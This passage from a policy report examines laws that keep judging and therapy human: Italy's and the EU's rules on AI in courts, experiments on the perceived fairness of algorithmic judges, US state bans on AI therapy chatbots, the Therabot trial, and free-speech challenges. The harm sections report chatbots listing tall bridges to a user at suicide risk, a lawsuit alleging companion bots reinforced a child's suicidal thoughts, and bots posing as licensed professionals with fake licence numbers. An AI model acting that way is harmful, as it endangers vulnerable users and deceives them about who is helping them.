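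Italian judges may still use AI tools, but until the EU's AI Act is fully in effect, the justice ministry must authorise any system that the ordinary courts test or use. The judiciary's governing council (CSM) responded with recommendations, *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (October 2025), whose aims include protecting judges' independence. Galgani's *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (2026) finds deep uncertainty about how the Italian rules will apply. For example, it is hard to say where assistance ends when a judge weighs the evidence herself but relies on a system's summary of two thousand pages, which determines what parts she sees.

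The AI Act is less definite than Italy's law. It classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case (European Union, 2024). Developers and users of high-risk systems have extra duties, including human oversight. The firmest statement is in the preamble, where the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity" (European Union, *Recital 61*, 2024). Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. The binding text refers only to systems that "assist" a court, so it is uncertain whether the Act would stop a member state from fully automating some judgments.

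In its examples, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a system that drafts judgments in small claims as high-risk, but not one that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The delay probably also prolongs the Italian ministry's control over which tools judges may use.

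Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies well beyond courts. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. But a state may authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal justice. Article 22 would therefore not stop an EU country from using machine judges, but the country would need a statute authorising them.

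In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22, which the digital rights network EDRi (2026) describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposed change. The wider package was still under negotiation in July 2026.

A December 2022 opinion of China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference and remain responsible for their decisions. Yet China has also made AI in the courts a national priority, and some of its systems draft judgments from earlier cases. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, warn that Chinese and common-law courts use the same terms, such as "transparency" and "fairness", for very different practices. Likewise, a rule that judges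 decide may mean less where their superiors expect them to follow the system's suggestions.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge had asked ChatGPT about an autistic child's right to therapy without extra charges and included its answers in his judgment. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. It held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

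### If the machine is more accurate

The most familiar reason for these rules is that AI makes mistakes. Tests with *JustEva* (2025), a toolkit for measuring how fairly language models apply the law, revealed significant fairness problems. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and they should be compared with human judges, who also make mistakes.

Algorithms often do better than judges when the two are compared. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York bail records to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. They estimated that following its predictions could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent without any increase in crime. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released.

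Language models have also done well on questions of law. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already put to US federal judges. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas the model followed precedent. Both experiments used invented cases, which were much tidier than a real trial with lying witnesses and missing documents. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, argues that direct comparisons can reveal as much about the humans as about the algorithms.

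Accuracy is also easier to define for some decisions than for others. A bail algorithm predicts whether someone will flee or reoffend, and later events may show whether it was right. No such test can show whether a robber whose victim died of a heart attack deserves seven years in prison or twelve. Researchers can measure how often a model agrees with past judges, but a model that agreed with them perfectly would copy their prejudices too.

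Accuracy therefore justifies keeping human judges only while they are more accurate than machines, and machines may already be better at some predictions. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues for keeping human judgment but accepts that the argument from accuracy will weaken as machines improve. China's opinion evidently has a different basis, since it applies at any level of technology.

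Eugene Volokh, an American legal scholar, thinks performance should decide whether a computer can serve as a judge. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) he proposes a contest in which a computer and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts evaluates them without knowing who wrote each one. If the computer's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as those of an average judge, he would accept it as a judge. It would not matter to him whether the computer understood anything, just as a patient cares more about a correct diagnosis than about how the doctor reached it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes him as saying that AI judges need only be "at least as fair as human judges".

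Volokh's test has the merit of holding human judges to the same standard. But language models are very good at writing persuasively, so they might pass it more easily than they should. A panel reading opinions one at a time could also miss a slight bias against one group that shows up only across thousands of cases. A state that adopted his proposal would need statistical audits as well as expert readers.

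### Reasons and accountability

Judges must usually give reasons for their decisions. The losing side needs the reasons to appeal, and later courts use them to decide similar cases, as Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. Many of the objections to AI judges first appeared when the typical algorithm produced a risk score without reasons, but current language models can write a full judgment.

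The reasons an AI writes for a decision may not be what produced it. People can also reach a conclusion on instinct and justify it afterwards. An AI is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can change the defendant's race in the file, run the case again and see whether the sentence changes, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the first hearing.

Aziz Huq, another American legal scholar, uses comparisons like this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines several grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and concludes that none supports it in general. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets enforceable standards of accuracy, privacy and equal treatment. He considers human discretion a poor benchmark because it has had "dismaying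 and socially destructive effects".

Huq is right that a bad decision, such as wrongly refusing someone bail, is no better because a human made it. His argument is less convincing about who controls the decision-maker. A government that wants harsher sentences must currently persuade hundreds of judges, replace them over many years or change the law. If a single model decided every case, whoever maintained it could make every sentence harsher at once. An appeal to another copy of the same model would give little protection.

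This objection would apply even to a model that judged better than people on the day it was installed. A state could reduce the danger by using several independently built systems, publishing every change to them and leaving appeals to humans. But the courts' independence would then depend largely on those human appeal judges.

### A hearing before a machine

Many people would object to a machine judge because they want someone to listen to them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in that the parties can present evidence and arguments to the person who decides. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, thinks a hearing respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges cannot offer this because they compute and do not deliberate.

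Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested how far the public shares this view. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 Americans, each of whom read one of three stories in which a man named John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a short sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

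| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| An outsider can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap between the human's and the algorithm's ratings was not statistically significantly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera. In the larger experiment, a hearing improved the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's, so participants evidently saw some point in addressing a machine.

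People thought an algorithm that offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both was still seen as fairer. A court could therefore close the gap only if the algorithm offered people more in these respects than a judge would have. That is possible, since an algorithm would have time to hear every bail application at length.

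Chen and colleagues also estimated how much different beliefs explained people's preference for the human. In the bail experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John accounted for 12 per cent, and about whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If they are roughly right, the gap should narrow as people come to see machines as accurate, though the stories had already described both decision-makers as highly accurate.

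The participants read about a stranger, and their own freedom was not at stake. Both experiments also took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so attitudes may have changed since.

Later research has found the gap again and an easy way to close it. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 7,651 participants in which they added a human judge who saw an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. This eliminated the gap overall, even when the judge barely examined the case, but only reduced it among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

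Good explanations can also improve how people rate automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 Germans about official decisions on moving an asylum seeker, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student to university. Explaining how the rules applied to the person's own case raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human decisions, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between them. General statements of the rules worked less well. None of these decisions came from a court, where the stakes are often higher.

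Public opinion is therefore a weak reason to reserve judging for humans. People prefer human judges, but most are satisfied if a human judge glances at the algorithm's answer. The philosophical argument is somewhat stronger, because a court could disrespect people without their noticing. Yet a machine that listened, asked questions and changed its answer in response to a good argument would give litigants much of what Fuller wanted, though it would still not be a member of the community whose law it applied.

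### Role-reversibility and mercy

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this last difference matters most. Their principle of *role-reversibility* is that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. A juror who votes to convict could one day be a defendant before a jury of her neighbours. That possibility should make her think "there but for the grace of God go I", and makes the verdict an act of self-government among equals. Because a machine that sends people to prison can never be sent there itself, they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

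Unlike the argument from accuracy, this one applies even if machines get better results than humans. An excellent machine judge would still stand permanently above the people it judged, as a wise and kind king would. Most democrats think a good king is less acceptable than a good parliament, for reasons unrelated to the king's competence. The argument will not persuade someone who finds the two equally acceptable.

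Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end could be restraint, since human judges might treat defendants carelessly if they knew they could never be in the same position. A machine has no comfortable life of its own to make it careless. On this view, democracies need role-reversibility because their judges are human, and might not need it with AI judges.

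In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) strengthen their original case by arguing that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could tell a machine to shorten one sentence in ten, so by mercy they must mean leniency from someone who could have insisted on the full punishment and who recognises something of himself in the offender.

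A French experiment gives this idea some support. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, used a game that penalised anyone who did not contribute fully to a shared fund. Offenders could choose whether a computer or a human observer would punish them. In one version, the computer picked at random between a lighter and a heavier penalty, while the observer could choose freely. Players thought the lighter penalty fairer when a person had chosen it. But when the penalty was uncertain and they had seriously broken the rule, they tended to prefer the computer. This suggests that people may value mercy from a human judge but not want to rely on it.

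Role-reversibility also fits some courts better than others. It applies best to criminal trials, where almost any adult could in theory be the defendant. An immigration judge who is a citizen, however, cannot be deported. In the camera dispute, one side is a company, and a judge can never be in a company's position, so the principle is much less useful for settling who should decide whether a lens was smudged.

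### The law's own authority

A rule that judges must be human limits the state itself, whereas the other laws in this report limit what people may make, sell or do, or whom they may dismiss. No company has a right to issue binding judgments, so a company loses nothing it was entitled to when a government turns down its AI judge. In EU law, the freedom to set up a business does not cover activities connected with the exercise of official authority. A government that keeps its courts human therefore does not need the kind of study that Barcelona lacked, and need not consider whether it is protecting judges from competition.

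Better performance does not settle who should judge. A judgment, like a law, binds people partly because of who made it and how. If an AI system drafted an excellent tax law, nobody would owe the tax until parliament passed it. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a similar point about the algorithms that already allocate welfare and assess criminal risk. They call the algorithms' decisions "acts of rule", which need authority from the people subject to them as well as good results.

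This argument supports allowing a state to insist on human judges, but not requiring it to. On Mei and Broyde's principles, representative institutions could perhaps authorise a machine judge, though some constitutions may prevent this. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which its drafters surely took to mean people. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", which leaves more room for argument about whether the tribunal's members must be human. A duty to keep humans in the role therefore has a firmer legal basis for judges than for cashiers or drivers, though this varies by country.

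A legislature that let AI decide cases would also give it a part in making law. Statutes are often vague, and judges have to decide what phrases such as "reasonable care" require in situations that lawmakers never imagined. If a machine made those choices, its developers' decisions about training would influence what the law becomes. That is a good reason for Italy to reserve interpretation, as well as the final ruling, for human judges. Paar (2026) argues that accepting AI judges would require a radical rethinking of the judiciary's role in a democracy, "and thus of law itself".

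However, human judges are expensive, and people have to wait for them. A defendant who spends months in jail before trial might reasonably prefer a prompt decision from an accurate machine. Someone owed €500 may never sue if a hearing costs more than that. The case for a human judge is strongest where a court can imprison someone or must settle what the law means, and weaker for small debts with few disputed facts. For such debts, a state could let a machine decide first and allow either side to insist on a human judge.

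Private arbitration is different because an arbitrator's authority comes mainly from the parties' agreement. French law still allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in domestic cases. If two companies knowingly choose an AI to arbitrate a dispute between them, it is hard to see whose equality or freedom the French rule protects. John Smith had less choice, since he could not buy the camera without agreeing to arbitration.

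## Chatbot therapy: licensing laws, free speech and the cost of refusing help

Since 2025, several American states have banned machine therapists. Unlike a state's refusal to use machine judges, which limits only the state itself, these bans stop willing patients from getting help. They reserve therapy for humans, even though many patients cannot find a human therapist. They also restrict conversation, which the US constitution protects much more strongly than trade.

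### What Illinois, Nevada and Rhode Island ban

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, the state's licensing department can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

Licensed therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and "supplementary support", such as keeping notes or finding referrals. If they record or transcribe a session, they need the client's written consent to use AI for supplementary support, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. AI may draft a treatment plan for the therapist to review and approve, but it may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make its own treatment decisions or detect emotions.

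These limits apply to a psychiatric nurse but not to a psychiatrist, because the Act excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional. Travis Gilly criticises this exemption in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The definition also means that a literal reading of the ban would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy themselves, which legislators can hardly have intended.

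The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) focuses on what companies build and claim. They may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or suggest that their systems are therapists or can provide such care. The bill is stricter with clinicians than Illinois is, allowing them to use AI only for administrative tasks, and it also covers psychiatrists.

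Rhode Island copied much of the Illinois law in June 2026 but made it more flexible. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) is clumsily worded, but it appears to allow a clinician to let AI talk to an existing patient who consents. It also exempts approved research and any tool cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices.

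| | Illinois | Nevada | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI therapy for the public | Banned unless a licensed professional conducts it | Banned if the system is specifically programmed for it | Banned unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| AI talking to a clinician's own patients | Banned, except for physicians' patients | Banned | Apparently allowed with consent and oversight |
| Tools the FDA has cleared | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
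| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | None for AI therapy itself |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont as states with bans. But Tennessee's law only stops companies from advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company. Utah allows mental health chatbots but makes them disclose that they are not human. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, as its sponsor described it in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026).

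The Illinois Act's stated purpose is to protect patients, but IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), which announced the signing, said the Act would also protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* says that the association, which represents the state's social workers, "led the charge" for Nevada's law. Therapists may sincerely believe that chatbots are dangerous, and they know more about therapy than most people. They also gain from a law that keeps out a cheap competitor, as funeral directors gained from the casket laws.

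### Enforcement and the chatbots outside the bans

Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reported that Illinois investigates complaints from the public and that the therapy app Ash had blocked users in the state. Rinehart (2025) summed up the message of the Illinois and Nevada laws as "humans only need apply" in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*.

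People can still describe their depression to a general-purpose chatbot. Nevada bans offering AI systems only if they are specifically programmed to provide mental health care. The Illinois Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy, which may protect a chatbot whose maker never calls it a therapist. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week.

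A company can avoid the bans by dropping the word "therapy" from its advertising, but this is harder for a company that runs clinical trials and tells patients what its product treats. The bans may therefore remove apps designed for treatment and leave people with chatbots not designed for it.

Pennsylvania, which is not on Ruder's list, targeted false claims instead. In May 2026 it sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes how a reporter then tried characters on five other sites and got a false Pennsylvania medical licence number from every one. A state can punish this deception without deciding whether AI should provide therapy.

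### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can treat people comes from Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Participants filled in questionnaires at the start and after four and eight weeks.

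| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

The three conditions are measured on different scales, so their rows cannot be compared. The depression scale runs from 0 to 27, and clinicians often regard a fall of five points as meaningful. Therabot users' scores fell by more than that on average, though people on the waiting list also improved. Users spent an average of about six hours with the chatbot and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists.

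Staff monitored Therabot's conversations during the trial and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. They corrected the chatbot another 13 times, for example when it gave medical advice. The trial therefore supports a supervised chatbot more than one that a company releases without supervision. However, the language models behind Therabot are now more than two years old, and current ones are far more capable.

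The waiting list is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment, but it cannot show whether Therabot is as good as a therapist. Another trial, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025), suggests that a chatbot may be worse. Spytska assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones either to a chatbot called Friend or to three sessions a week with a human therapist. Anxiety fell by 30 to 35 per cent with the chatbot and by 45 to 50 per cent with the therapists, depending on the scale used. However, few health services could offer everyone three sessions a week.

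Later evidence on Ash, the app that blocked Illinois users, is encouraging but weaker. Hull and colleagues (2025) followed 305 of its users for ten weeks and found that their depression and anxiety decreased. The study had no comparison group, and many people seek help when they feel worst and would have improved anyway.

### Harm and the shortage of therapists

Chatbots have also responded badly to people in danger. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested models and commercial therapy bots with a message from a user who had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and some listed the bridges. Newer models may recognise the risk more often, but a suicidal person needs the right response every time.

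The worst allegations concern companion chatbots, not trial products. A 2024 lawsuit blamed Character.AI for a child's suicide. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) recounts the lawsuit's claim that the site's chatbots drew the boy into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

Subtler harm is harder to measure. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

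These risks have to be weighed against a severe shortage of human help. In 2024, about 122 million Americans, more than a third of the population, lived in areas the federal government classed as short of mental health professionals. In the government's household survey that year, only about half of adults with a mental illness had received any treatment. Some of the rest did not want it, and others could not afford it even where therapists were available. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban could deny Nevadans safe and effective treatment before anyone has weighed the consequences.

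### Is a chatbot's advice speech or treatment?

If these laws regulated only trade, they would easily pass rational basis review, since a legislator could reasonably fear that a chatbot might harm a patient. But therapy consists mostly of talking, and the First Amendment protects speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces *strict scrutiny*, which few laws survive. Under this test, which also applies to laws that sort people by race, the government must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and closely fits that purpose.

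For years, states argued that a therapist's words were professional conduct, which they could regulate as freely as surgery. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* made that argument much harder to sustain. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, offers only talk therapy. A state law barred her from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let her support a minor's gender transition. Two lower courts treated the law as a regulation of conduct and applied rational basis review. On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one.

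Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech did not become conduct just because Colorado called it "treatment". The state could avoid strict scrutiny if it restricted speech only because the speech was closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as selling contraband. It could also avoid it if its reasons were unrelated to the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires covers someone who burns a flag in protest. Colorado's law met neither condition. It also favoured one side of a dispute, which Gorsuch considered an especially serious breach of the First Amendment.

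Illinois therefore cannot defend its ban just by saying that a chatbot delivers treatment. However, the ban applies whatever opinion the chatbot expresses. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting what counsellors discuss without taking sides would raise a "more difficult question", and suggested that it might deserve less scrutiny. Gorsuch noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and Illinois could say that its law does the same. But he also noted that the first state law licensing counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, so Illinois could not claim a long tradition of reserving this kind of conversation for licensed professionals.

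The North Carolina drone case is closer to the AI bans in one respect, because it concerned who may provide information. Michael Jones wanted to sell aerial photographs and 3D models with location data, and the state told him he needed a surveyor's licence. His lawyers said he could lawfully sell a photograph of a plot of land but would commit a crime if he added a scale bar.

The Fourth Circuit ruled against him in May 2024 (Robertson, Associated Press, 2024). It considered whether the speech had economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it took place in public, and whether the state was trying to suppress dissent. It decided that the licence rule regulated conduct, so it applied a relaxed form of scrutiny. An AI therapy ban would do very well on this test, because therapy affects health and takes place in private, and the ban has nothing to do with dissent.

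The Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's appeal on 20 April 2026, three weeks after *Chiles*. The denial leaves the Fourth Circuit's ruling in force in that circuit's states but does not endorse it. In *Petition for Rehearing*, Guidry, Gedge and Knight (2026) asked the Court to reconsider, arguing that the Fourth Circuit's test would probably have let Colorado win in *Chiles*. The request was still pending in mid-June, according to MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026).

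None of the three states in the table is in the Fourth Circuit. Illinois is in the Seventh, which ruled in 2025 for a "death doula" whom Indiana had ordered to stop advising families about funerals without a funeral director's licence. The Second Circuit took a third approach to New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice. As Guidry and colleagues note, it told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a real but not necessarily perfect fit between the law and an important aim. A court might well treat AI therapy laws the same way, since they also reserve personal advice for people with a licence.

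A chatbot has no free speech rights of its own, so a challenger would have to rely on the company's right to speak or on users' right to hear. In May 2025, the federal judge in Florida hearing the lawsuit over the child's suicide declined, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. If other courts also decline to treat chatbot output as speech, most of the constitutional problem would be resolved. They seem unlikely to do so for a therapy app whose makers wrote its exercises and trained it to give particular advice, because those choices resemble an author's.

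Rules against false claims, such as Nevada's and Tennessee's, are the least vulnerable to challenge, since the First Amendment gives fraud little protection. Complete bans are the most vulnerable. A court applying either strict or intermediate scrutiny could ask why the state did not just require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and refer users in crisis to a human. Rhode Island could answer that it bans only tools that no federal regulator has cleared. Illinois could not say the same, and a challenger could cite its boast about protecting jobs as evidence that safety was not its only aim.

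### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

Federal law could also preempt state bans. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump then tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order on a national AI policy, issued on 11 December 2025.

A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. Officials were also asked to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for some, including those on child safety. That exception might save a ban on chatbot therapy for children, but it would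 do less to protect a ban for adults.

The states kept regulating AI. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that some, including Illinois, were regulating it more, and Rhode Island and Vermont passed their therapy laws that month. Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy in late October, and the state bans were still law when Ruder counted them in November. As of December 2026, a company that wants to overturn a ban has a better argument under free speech than under preemption.

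That could change if the FDA approves a generative chatbot as a treatment. Federal law limits the safety requirements that states may add for medical devices, and the extent of those limits depends on the type of approval. Courts have disagreed about similar conflicts over drugs. In 2014 a federal judge stopped Massachusetts from banning an FDA-approved opioid, but in 2025 the Fourth Circuit let West Virginia keep its restrictions on an approved abortion pill. Rhode Island avoids the conflict through its exemption.

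### Lobel's automation rights

Orly Lobel, an American legal scholar, thinks the law should sometimes require the use of AI. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she argues that regulators tend to compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the people who would otherwise do the work. She therefore argues that a right to have a human in the loop should be accompanied by a right to a fully automated decision where AI does better. Such *automation rights* would require hospitals, employers and governments to use the better system.

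American negligence law contains a version of this duty. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug company lost barges in a storm after failing to equip its tugs with working radios, which would have received weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the company liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A hospital that ignored a much more accurate diagnostic system might one day lose a similar case.

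Lobel's comparison is the right one for safety. Waymo's crash record, for example, is only meaningful when compared with that of human drivers. It is harder to argue that AI must be used wherever its average record is better. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, warn that malpractice law could push hospitals into relying on machines for diagnosis. Doctors would then lose the skill to notice a machine's mistakes, and would produce fewer independent diagnoses from which future systems could learn. The paper proposes changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved, which might mean accepting slightly worse diagnoses today to get better ones in twenty years.

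Another reply is that a human may be involved for reasons besides accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several such roles, including taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of the person affected. Comparing error rates leaves these roles out. Lobel could accept this and still ask lawmakers to specify which role they intend, since many laws on human oversight do not.

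A right to use a chatbot is also much easier to justify than a duty to use one. If an insurer could show that a chatbot reduced depression more per dollar than a therapist, a duty to use the better system might become an excuse to stop paying for therapists, and patients who needed a person would lose out. The Therabot trial never compared the chatbot with a therapist, so it does not support such a duty, but it does support a more modest right for adults to use a supervised chatbot when they would otherwise get no treatment.

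### Who pays for keeping therapy human

The Illinois ban mainly harms people who cannot afford a therapist or find one with an open appointment, and who may go months with untreated depression. A resident who can afford a weekly session loses almost nothing. Most restrictions on cheaper competitors do less harm to each person. In France, for example, a reader who orders a book online pays €3 for delivery.

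The people who gain from a ban are harder to identify. Some would have been made worse by a bad chatbot and will never know it. If the ban is meant to protect patients, its harms and benefits fall on the same group, so better trials could show whether it is worthwhile. A legislature could make the ban expire unless lawmakers renew it based on the evidence, or it could exempt products that pass a trial, as Rhode Island nearly does by relying on the FDA.

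Evidence of that kind would not settle the matter if the aim were social. A state might want to keep therapists in work, or want people in distress to turn to one another rather than to a company's product. Those aims are reasonable, but patients who went without help would bear the burden of a benefit that everyone shared, and they are among the people least able to bear it. Taxpayers could instead fund enough therapists to treat them.

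Training those therapists would take years. In the meantime, a state could allow supervised chatbots only for people who had waited more than, say, six weeks for an appointment, much as Hesse's Catholic bishops accepted Sunday opening for automated shops only in villages with no supermarket nearby. But once chatbots had shortened the queue, the state might be under less pressure to pay for the therapists.

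## Which justifications held up, and how a new law would fare

As of December 2026, no court has ruled on Illinois's ban on AI therapy or on Italy's decision to leave judging to humans. Courts have ruled on the other six groups of laws below and left the restrictions in place each time.

| Restriction | Main aim | Test | Result | Who paid | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: only handlooms may weave certain cloth | Rural employment | Reasonable restriction on trade | Upheld, 1993 | Cloth buyers, power-loom owners and workers | Since 1950, with a shorter list since 1996 |
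| Arkansas: six-man train crews | Safety | Due process and Commerce Clause | Upheld, 1968 | Railways | 1907 to 1972 |
| China: extra compensation when AI replaces an employee | Keeping business risk off workers | Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law | Workers won | Employers, perhaps job applicants | Still applied |
| Hesse: staff-free shops closed on Sundays | A shared day of rest | Whether the law on shop hours covered them | Closure upheld, 2023 | Shop owners and Sunday customers | Under a year, until an exemption |
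| France and Germany: bans on dwarf-throwing, laser games and face veils | Dignity; for veils, "living together" | Public order, free movement, human rights | All upheld | A performer, a games company, veiled women | Veil ban in force since 2011 |
| France: €3 charge for book delivery | Cultural diversity | EU free movement of goods | Upheld, 2026 | People who buy books online | Since 2023 |
| Italy: only human judges decide cases | Authority and independence of the courts | None yet | No ruling | Litigants who wait | Since 2025 |
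| Illinois: no AI therapy | Patients' safety | Probably free speech | No ruling | Patients who cannot get a therapist | Since 2025 |

Courts have ruled against similar measures, including Barcelona's cap on private-hire cars, Greece's power to block layoffs, and the casket laws of Tennessee and Louisiana.

### Patterns and exceptions

European courts accept social aims much more readily than the protection of a trade. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018) makes the same distinction for regulated professions. It lists aims that can justify restricting who may practise one, including transport safety, the protection of workers, cultural policy, the proper administration of justice and the quality of craft work, and it excludes grounds "of a purely economic nature". American law is less consistent, since the Tenth Circuit accepted the protection of funeral directors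 as an aim in itself. Even in Europe, an acceptable aim may not be enough, as Greece lost *AGET Iraklis* although it was partly trying to protect workers.

The distinction also depends on how a court describes the law. India's Act seems to protect a trade, since its purpose is to protect the handloom industry, but the Supreme Court upheld it for the sake of poor weavers.

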